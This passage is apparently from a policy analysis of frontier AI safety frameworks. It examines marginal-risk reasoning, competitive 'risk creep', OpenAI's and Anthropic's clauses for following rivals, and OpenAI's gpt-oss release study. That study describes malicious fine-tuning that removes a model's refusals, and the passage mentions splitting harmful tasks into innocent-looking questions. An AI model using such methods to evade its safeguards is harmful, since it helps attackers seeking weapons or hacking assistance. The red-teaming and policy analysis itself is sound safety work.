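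Williams and colleagues point out that it's hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more fatal crashes. In AI, where competition is intense, they think standards could fall rapidly unless a government steps in. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how the same pressure can arise even before anyone has published a dangerous model. If one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions for triggering its safeguards, others have a reason to match them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one framework's marginal-risk clause for making the company's risk tolerance depend on what other companies do, when the company should have set it beforehand.

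Expectations alone can have this effect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that if developers count models they expect competitors to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will. Two developers with unpublished models of equal ability could both publish on the grounds that the other was about to, even if neither would have gone first, and each prediction would then appear correct.

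The companies acknowledge much of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* uses the term "risk creep" for small increases in risk that compound across models, and accepts that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone. This admission is somewhat more credible because the Forum's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gain freedom when the baseline moves. OpenAI also raised the problem of successive releases when it published gpt-oss, its 2025 family of open-weight models.

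But the Forum also makes a serious case against a fixed standard. A developer that keeps to 2023 limits could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and might not be able to maintain those limits without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

In the invented example, suppose a careless rival publishes the model at 81. The remaining developers stay at 80 and lose customers, while attackers download the rival's model. The developers' restraint hasn't kept open models below the danger line, but it does stop them from treating 81 as the new starting point and moving on to 84 and 87. Any further rise then depends on the careless rival or on others who ignore the limit. This benefit is smaller than the critics' simplest diagram suggests, and the careful developers lose more the longer they hold back alone.

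### How the warning window shrinks

A moving baseline can also reduce the time that society has to prepare. Suppose the best closed model now scores 74 on the invented scale, and the closed frontier rises by 14 points a year. The best open-weight model scores 67. The closed frontier therefore passed 67 half a year ago, and the warning window is six months. In general, the lead in months is

12 × (closed score − open score) ÷ points gained per year.

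The table shows what happens to the lead when another developer publishes.

| What the developer publishes | Best open score | Closed lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67 | 6 months |
| An exact match for the best open model | 67 | 6 months |
| A model 3 points above the best open model | 70 | 3.4 months |
| A match for the best closed model | 74 | None |

One permitted release shortens the lead by about 2.6 months. The most advanced of the newly downloadable abilities arrives that much earlier than it would have under a steady six-month lag, and anyone who planned to use that time for repairs loses it.

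The closed frontier keeps rising, though, so the lead begins to grow again the next day. To keep pace, open developers would have to publish almost five models a year, each 3 points better than the last. The average lead would widen at four a year and shrink at five. Small steps can therefore erode the window permanently only if they come often.

A limit on steps can even protect the window, compared with having no rule. A company with an unpublished model at 74 would have to hold it back and release one at 70 or below, which preserves 3.4 months that an unrestricted release would have eliminated. The absolute limit of 80 would let that company publish the model at 74 and end the lead immediately. It would protect the window only for abilities above 80, which are the ones that matter most if the limit is set in the right place. To preserve warning time below 80 as well, a government would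 need a delay rule in addition to the absolute limit.

The critics' case has a limit, shown in the second row of the table. Models that only match an existing open-weight model in every ability that matters cannot shorten a window that has already closed, however many are released. Erosion requires new abilities to become downloadable. That can happen through openly permitted increases, like the 3-point steps, through mistaken comparisons, or because developers count closed models in the baseline.

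**Mistaken comparisons.** If a developer believes the best open-weight model scores 70 when it really scores 67, it can publish a model at 70 as an exact match and still raise the best open-weight score by 3 points. Williams and colleagues explain that this could happen because companies have trouble assessing even their own models, and competitors' claims about theirs may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that aren't comparable. A developer can reduce this error for open-weight models by downloading them and testing them directly, but it can't download the weights of a closed model.

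It may also underestimate what a skilled team could get out of its own model after release. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest whenever the training data, tools or form of release change materially.

These errors raise the baseline over time, even if developers overrate and underrate their rivals equally often. A developer that underrates its rival may delay a harmless release, but it can correct that later. If it overrates its rival, it may publish something new, which can't be undone.

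Risk accumulates fastest when developers include closed models in the baseline. A developer that counts the closed model at its full 74, ignoring its safeguards, can claim that an equally capable open-weight release adds no risk, even though it ends a six-month lead. The developer could repeat this argument at every later stage. In the example, the closed frontier will pass 80 in about five months, and an open-weight copy could follow as soon as someone was able to build it.

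The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote with Z.AI also compares open-weight releases with the closed frontier, but with more safeguards. It calls for the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continued monitoring when a release exceeds the frontier, standard evaluation and shared safety guidance when it equals the frontier, and only lighter measures when it is well below. The model at 74 would get the middle level of scrutiny, even though it would close the warning window for everything from 67 upwards.

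But the scale determines how much checking a model gets, not whether the developer may publish it. The framework also has "red lines", outcomes defined as unacceptable whatever rivals have done, and a release that crosses one is suspended. Because small increases across successive releases can compound, the framework says developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the release threshold. That review would catch the problem in the first table if developers carried it out and were willing to act on the result.

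### A shorter window, weaker safeguards and wasted time

Critics often group these together under "eroding safety", but they call for different remedies. When a company with a closed model weakens its refusals to match a rival, criminals may get more help from the model immediately. But nobody can download it, and the company can restore the refusals next week. The warning window becomes more dangerous but stays the same length. Williams and colleagues' two dynamics concern weaker safeguards of this kind, so they don't by themselves show that open-weight models will catch up sooner. The exception is security, because if a company relaxes its protection against theft and somebody steals the weights and posts them online, the window ends.

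The delay can also be wasted, even if it isn't shortened. If software companies, hospitals and governments spend the six months on other things, attackers will find the same weaknesses when the open-weight model arrives, and lengthening the delay won't help much until somebody uses it to fix them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reason to worry about this. Known spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI. Private investment in generative AI alone reached $33.9 billion in 2024. Developers have limited incentives to pay for society's defences because they bear only part of the potential cost of AI risks. There is also little evidence so far on which defences work.

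Where preparation does work, it also changes the first example. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 notes that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. If better-protected networks moved the danger line from 80 to 85, the seventh release at 81 would be tolerable. Tse and colleagues build this into their thresholds, which depend partly on how much harm a society can absorb at the time of release. This also answers part of the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about static standards, because an absolute limit can change when there is evidence that defences have improved or threats have grown. The critics reject raising it merely because a competitor has published something more dangerous.

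### Small shares of a large harm

In his post, Krueger also made an argument that commenters rebutted. He estimated that three to ten developers are at the frontier of AI, so one developer's marginal risk should naively be at least a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, he argued, a tenth of that chance is probably still unacceptable.

A commenter replied that the share could be much smaller, because any one of several developers could cause the same disaster on its own. In the commenter's scenario, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of making it safe by then, and the first to build one decides the outcome. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Multiplying this by the 90% chance that the first one is unsafe gives an 89.28%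 chance of catastrophe. With two developers, the chance is 86.4%.

The third developer therefore added only 2.88 percentage points, compared with 72 for the first and 14.4 for the second. Philosophers and lawyers call such a harm overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even without any one of its causes.

This corrects Krueger's arithmetic but doesn't excuse the developers, and the commenter called the scenario terrible. Each of the three can truthfully say that the world would be only 2.88 points safer if it alone stopped. Yet if all three stopped, the danger in this scenario would disappear. Even if recorded perfectly, the three developers' marginal risks add up to only 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the real total. In the earlier example of seven releases, adding up the 3-point steps would have given the right total.

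Krueger accepted that his estimate was too simple and said he would amend the post. He noted, correctly, that the estimate works better when the risks are small. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 2.97%, and the third developer would account for almost a third of it. He also pointed out that developers use similar technology, so their failures are likely to coincide, which makes any one developer's share smaller still.

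Williams and colleagues offer a legal parallel. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. Some courts would still hold every company liable for failing to protect the worker, because otherwise none would be responsible for a death that their combined negligence caused.

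The commenter acknowledged that the calculation leaves out the possibility that developers agree to hold back, and the growing chance that one of them breaks the agreement as the number of developers rises. Krueger thought that at odds this bad even a selfish developer might prefer not to start, since it would be risking its own life too. The developers would then mainly need a way to trust that the others would also stop, more than they would need to resist a temptation to cheat.

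## Safety frameworks that let a company follow its rivals

A company that would accept strict limits if its rivals did the same can write that condition into its safety framework. It can promise strong safeguards but keep the right to weaken them, or to leave out stronger ones, if competitors are less careful. This falls between keeping a fixed limit whatever rivals do and holding that matching an earlier release is always harmless.

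Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 compared their models with competitors' in some way: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained their reasons in any detail, and Anthropic has since replaced its clause with a very different arrangement.

### OpenAI's four conditions

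OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers model capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

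Under the marginal-risk section of its safety framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area, on four conditions, if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model could greatly increase the risk in the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

The company must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, by checking what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. The second check may be harder. Williams and colleagues point out that companies keep some safeguards secret, that testing a model's answers won't reveal all of them, and that two companies can achieve equal protection by different methods. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, let alone a competitor's.

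Confirmation is easier when the rival has published its weights, because then there is no monitoring or banning of users to assess. It's hardest when the rival hasn't released the model. OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it.

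OpenAI must also judge that weaker safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk". It makes this judgement itself and hasn't defined "meaningfully". The comparison starts from the world after the rival's release, so the baseline moves with each such release. The framework sets no limit on the total effect of several adjustments, so small reductions in safeguards could accumulate.

The third condition is that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, which gives employees, regulators and customers a chance to object. The acknowledgement could also hurt the company in court. Williams and colleagues explain that a developer that recognises a risk, adopts safeguards against it and later weakens them will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A lawyer might therefore advise against ever using the clause.

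Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. The company says this is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and to some extent it would. In the earlier example, five companies' safeguards each stop 90 of every 100 harmful requests, until one company's safeguards drop to 60. Under OpenAI's condition, the other four could go down to 61 but not to 60. If every company followed this rule, it would never weaken the industry's weakest safeguards. But the four careful companies could each let through 39 harmful requests per 100 instead of 10, provided they judged that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase.

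The condition gives much less protection when the rival's model is open-weight. Suppose 60 of a hundred novices can break into a network using the rival's model, while the safeguards on OpenAI's equally capable closed model limit that number to 10. OpenAI could weaken those safeguards until 50 novices succeeded and still be more protective than the rival, so the only remaining limit would be its own judgement about overall risk.

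When the rival's model is closed, the same condition makes it hard for OpenAI to justify releasing open weights, because it could hardly claim that an open-weight model is better protected than a closed one. The condition therefore helps preserve the warning window while only closed models have a capability. Once an open-weight model has that capability, the condition does little to keep the safeguards on closed models strong.

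Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions through a less conspicuous part of the framework. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, including public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI attached none of the four conditions to this step. A careless competitor could therefore affect what the group regards as sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a requirement. The group only makes recommendations; OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

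### A trigger tied to 2021

OpenAI's test of whether a model is dangerous changes less than its safeguards can. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021". This baseline is fixed and predates ChatGPT. If ten open-weight models already gave novices this help, an eleventh model with the same ability would still cross the threshold.

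For biology, then, OpenAI's threshold for classifying a model as High is fixed, but the safeguards can change. OpenAI must classify a model that meets the threshold as High regardless of what rivals have released, and then either apply the usual safeguards or explain why weaker ones are enough. Even if it chooses weaker ones, the classification still records how much more dangerous AI has become since 2021.

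The other areas are less consistent. A model is High for self-improvement if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it has the same effect as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", has no date. If "existing" means at the time of testing, an open-weight model may already have removed some of those bottlenecks, and a later model with the same skill might not reach the threshold.

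A more general rule makes that reading less likely. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI, using existing tools (for example, those available in 2021). A rival's release therefore shouldn't take hacking off the list of dangers, but it is less clear whether it could affect where a particular model falls on the scale. OpenAI is rewriting the framework and could settle this by adding a date to the cybersecurity threshold. The 2025 version was still in use in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations, but said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

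### Anthropic's clause, from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It included an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI itself could help with the defence. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments. This exception had little to do with marginal risk, because Anthropic was reserving the right to build powerful AI to stop somebody rather than claiming that its own models would add little danger.

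In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause. It applied if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because the extra risk from its own models "would be small". If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

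Anthropic's 2024 clause is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because the rival only had to be on track to pass the threshold. Acting on such a prediction is risky, since the rival could have run into technical trouble after Anthropic lowered its safeguards, which would have made Anthropic the careless developer.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still had a footnote containing the clause that let the company follow its rivals. The policy's opening, however, sounded unconditional. It described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary, and when Anthropic dropped it, a large part of the dispute was about how firm the promise had been.

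### Version 3

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company has kept this division through four smaller revisions, most recently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

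For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic distinguishes what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, the company will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, limits on who can get exemptions, and security against theft. If a model could stand in for the rare specialists needed to design new weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry but won't commit to meeting it alone. Under that standard, developers would make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security that can resist theft by states.

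Anthropic has removed its permission to lower existing safeguards, so of the two companies, only OpenAI now has an explicit clause allowing it to reduce its current protections after a rival's release. But Anthropic's future protections depend more on its rivals than before. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that the company used to start from a high level of safeguards and could come down if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and adds stronger safeguards if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

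Appendix A of the policy contains these commitments. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

The first commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can. Under a third commitment, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant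 effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

The second commitment doesn't apply if even one rival is careless. If two competitors are about to build highly capable models and only one is being very careful, Anthropic has no duty to match the careful one, because the commitment applies only if both can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic may still choose to delay, and in April 2026 it added a statement that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

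Lack of information has opposite effects under the two companies' rules. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has convincing evidence that a rival is careless, so its default is to keep them. Anthropic is required to delay only if it has convincing evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, so its default is to continue with its own plan. Because AI companies know little about each other's unreleased models, this difference could matter more than the exact wording of the conditions.

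When the commitments start to apply also depends on how Anthropic defines a highly capable model. Part of that definition is dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic clarified in July means an increase in the overall pace of progress. That part wouldn't be met if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down by as much.

### Marginal risk inside Anthropic's reports

Version 3 still allows marginal-risk reasoning. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that danger. The company has promised to say when it considers a model dangerous in absolute terms, even if it thinks the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

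If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also disclose how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

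These rules address one problem with judging each model separately, because they require Anthropic to state the total risk as well as its own share. They don't set a level of total risk at which the company must stop.

Anthropic sets a fixed baseline in a footnote. To decide whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts, it asks whether a team would otherwise have to recruit such an expert "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". As with OpenAI's 2021 date, a newer open-weight model can't make the threshold harder to reach. The footnote applies only to new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic gives no date for known ones. However, the Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that the company used a fixed 2023 baseline more generally when assessing models before safeguards were applied.

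### Why Anthropic gave up a promise to act alone

Anthropic defends version 3 by arguing that the total risk from AI depends on several developers. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued without any, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might end up less safe.

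A company that stays at the frontier can reduce risk through its research and its influence on governments and competitors. If it stops development alone, it gives up that reduction, so stopping makes the world safer only if it removes more risk than the company would have reduced by continuing. When rivals are about to build equally dangerous models anyway, stopping alone may remove little risk. But every company can reason this way, and if they all do, none of them stops. Anthropic therefore calls this a collective action problem and wants outside bodies to set standards for everyone.

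The logic is sound, but a company that wants to keep selling its models has a strong interest in a high estimate of b, the benefit that is supposed to justify staying in the race. That benefit is small unless the company remains more careful than its rivals, and it disappears if keeping up with them means taking the same shortcuts on safety.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, clear evidence of danger would persuade other companies and governments to act. But once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer show that the risk was low, and the results weren't enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were available by the time the trials ended. The US government had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards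 that the old policy implied for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND considers that level of security "currently not possible".

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar argument about slowing down. It calls for "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures that change companies' incentives and make companies easier to monitor.

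### Karnofsky's defence, and the objections

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it mainly as correcting a badly designed policy. He thinks the old policy implied that Anthropic would need protection against state-backed theft for models that might arrive within about two years. He saw no way to do this without pausing for a long time, possibly years. He expects that in the current political climate, a company that paused alone would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He thinks pausing alone might sometimes be right, but he doesn't think anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

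Karnofsky also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty. Staff had a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would force the company to stop. They can be more candid in a report that has no automatic consequences. He credits the old policy with one clear achievement, the protections against users who try to trick Anthropic's models into helping with biological or chemical weapons. He believes this goal worked because it was difficult but achievable, and he wants the company's new list of public safety goals to have the same effect.

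Williams and Freund, who also worked on the GovAI brief about competitors, first reacted negatively but became more favourable after studying the policy. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used its exception, which would have given it a reason to argue the extra risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could admit that it didn't intend to keep the promise and offer other measures instead. They prefer the third, and note that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in force.

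They worry most that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a well-known promise would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps regulators. Publishing a report that concludes the risk is too high, and then releasing the model anyway, probably won't cause the same reaction. A pause could also have been a credible warning that helped solve the collective problem. They are less troubled than other critics because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

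Some of those critics feel misled because they had taken the promise as binding and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. This matters for the new policy too, since its value depends on people believing the company's goals and reports. Anthropic sets those goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports, and it has to bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggest relatively undemanding commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of capability. They add that if Anthropic really thinks only collective action can work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

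They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. Anthropic's policy was the model for many other frameworks, so its example has more influence than most.

The third option keeps the incentive that Williams and Freund object to in the second. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that it adds little to the risk, and it still has a reason to underestimate how much it adds. The third option is better because the policy requires Anthropic to publish the comparison and, in the most important cases, to persuade its board and the Trust. Whether this is enough depends on how willing those bodies are to refuse.

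### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four companies say much less about their rivals. The table uses the framework versions that Williams and colleagues examined in October 2025.

| Company and version | Compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | How strongly the company protects the weights |
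| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the "critical" risk threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses the threshold for weapons or hacking |

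Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't mention competitors' models. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of all the procedures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision about security. The earlier version, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, referred to similar models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version refers to similar models with weaker security. This is a worse reason to relax security, because a competitor's poor security is no evidence that the model would be harmless if stolen.

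Meta's test is the most permissive as written. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe wouldn't happen without it. Suppose two models could each guide a terrorist through making the same weapon. Neither would reach the threshold, because the terrorist could use the other. The owners of the five asbestos mines had the same excuse. It's unclear how literally Meta applies the test.

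Meta also considers a model's benefits when deciding how to release models below the critical threshold. Williams and colleagues note that this could make Meta more willing to release a model with weaker safeguards. Other companies that compare themselves with Meta could then relax their own safeguards, even though the benefits that persuaded Meta have nothing to do with their models.

In the Meta, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks, the comparison can affect whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can use it to choose weaker protections for a model they already recognise as dangerous. The first approach is harder for outsiders to check. If Microsoft decided that a model added little to what existing open-weight models could do, it might never classify the model as dangerous, so there would be no reduction in safeguards for outsiders to notice.

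### Any rival, or only open models?

Of the six, only Microsoft names open-weight models as part of its baseline. Google DeepMind's "publicly available models" include them, but could also include closed models that the public can use through a website. Amazon's "existing tools" might include other AI models. OpenAI's clause applies to any frontier developer, and so did Anthropic's from 2024 until version 3.

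Microsoft's choice is better justified, because an open-weight model will stay available. When a rival with a closed model restores its refusals, a competitor that relaxed its safeguards in response no longer has that justification. OpenAI's clause does not require it to restore its safeguards when this happens, though such a requirement would be simple to add. A rival's temporary lapse could therefore lead to a permanent reduction in OpenAI's safeguards, even though both companies could reverse their changes.

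But an open-weight baseline can only rise, which makes it prone to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about in its 2025 report. The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question and did not recommend a fixed one. It suggested that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as those currently common in the industry, and share enough information for others to do the same. This would stop a company from using its worst competitor as an excuse for weaker standards, but it would not stop a slow decline in which most companies took part.

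### Has anyone used a clause?

No company appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses by early December 2026. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used its clause. When it released gpt-oss in 2025, it compared the model with other open-weight models but didn't announce that it was lowering its required safeguards under the clause.

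OpenAI had an obvious occasion to consider following its rivals in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and tightened its security and monitoring. It didn't mention competitors' safeguards as a reason to do less. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that designation, and needed stronger safeguards.

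So a company whose framework lets it lower its safety standards to match its rivals won't necessarily do so. The pause is also some evidence against the idea that no frontier developer will ever slow down alone, although two weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind.

Anthropic never announced that it was using the clause it had from 2024 to 2026. Its July 2026 policy describes a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead without strong protections, and says this "has not yet arisen". In August, Anthropic concluded that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In Axios' account, Anthropic based this conclusion on its own precautions rather than a competitor's lack of them.

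Still, Anthropic had already changed its policy because of its competitors. It expected that keeping its promise might one day mean stopping while others continued, so it withdrew the promise beforehand and never had to use the exception. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison with rivals part of their risk assessments, so they could rely on it for every release without invoking a separate clause. The absence of an announcement from them is therefore weak evidence that they haven't relied on it.

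## How OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The company argued that even a maliciously altered gpt-oss would fall short of OpenAI's High threshold and would add little to what people could already download. This is OpenAI's best-known use of marginal-risk reasoning, and it didn't involve the company's clause about careless rivals.

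The larger of the two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. On standard tests of reasoning and coding, the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. OpenAI did its safety study on the larger model, so "gpt-oss" here means that one.

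OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model, as published, didn't reach the company's threshold for High capability in any of the three areas it tracks. OpenAI also concluded that an attacker couldn't train gpt-oss further to reach that threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

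The first question sets an absolute test, which in biology is measured against the tools of 2021. The second question uses a moving baseline, the best open-weight models available when OpenAI was deciding. OpenAI asked the second question only about biology, where gpt-oss was strongest, so its public justification on hacking relies only on the absolute test.

### Building the most dangerous version

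Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measure is flawed because an attacker will modify the model. They tried to modify gpt-oss as a capable attacker would, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. After this training, the model almost never refused them, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. It didn't release either version.

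OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is generous compared with the cost of originally training gpt-oss. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, gives estimates of $4.2 million to $8.4 million for renting the computing power.

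For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate the most an attacker could get from the public version by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. In the hacking tests, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

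Wallace and colleagues say they gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open-weight model once it is out. This is reasonable, since the developer's one real choice is whether to publish, but the lack of control after release is also a reason to watch the total risk.

### What the tests found

The table gives the results for the maliciously tuned versions of gpt-oss.

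| Test | Compared with open rivals | Compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Within the margin of error of all three | Below | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that specialists rarely write down | Level with Kimi K2 | About equal | Above the 80th percentile, below the experts' consensus answers |
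| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below | Below the median |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Significantly above all three | Below | Below the 80th percentile |
| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About equal | No overall figure |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not compared | 3 points below | Not measured |
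| Simulated networks to break into | Not compared | Both zero without help | Not measured |

In biology, the tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, though often by only a little, and it scored below o3 on most tests. On the multiple-choice test, Wallace and colleagues put the tuned model one point ahead of o3, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. The difference may arise because the study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the published one. Some of the tests have margins of error several points wide, so a one-point gap in either direction means little.

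The TroubleshootingBench results weaken OpenAI's comparison the most. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. For each one, they described mistakes and the failed experiments that resulted, and the models had to work out what had gone wrong. The procedures were unpublished and could not be found online, so no model could have memorised the answers. Both the tuned gpt-oss and the original did significantly better than the rival open models.

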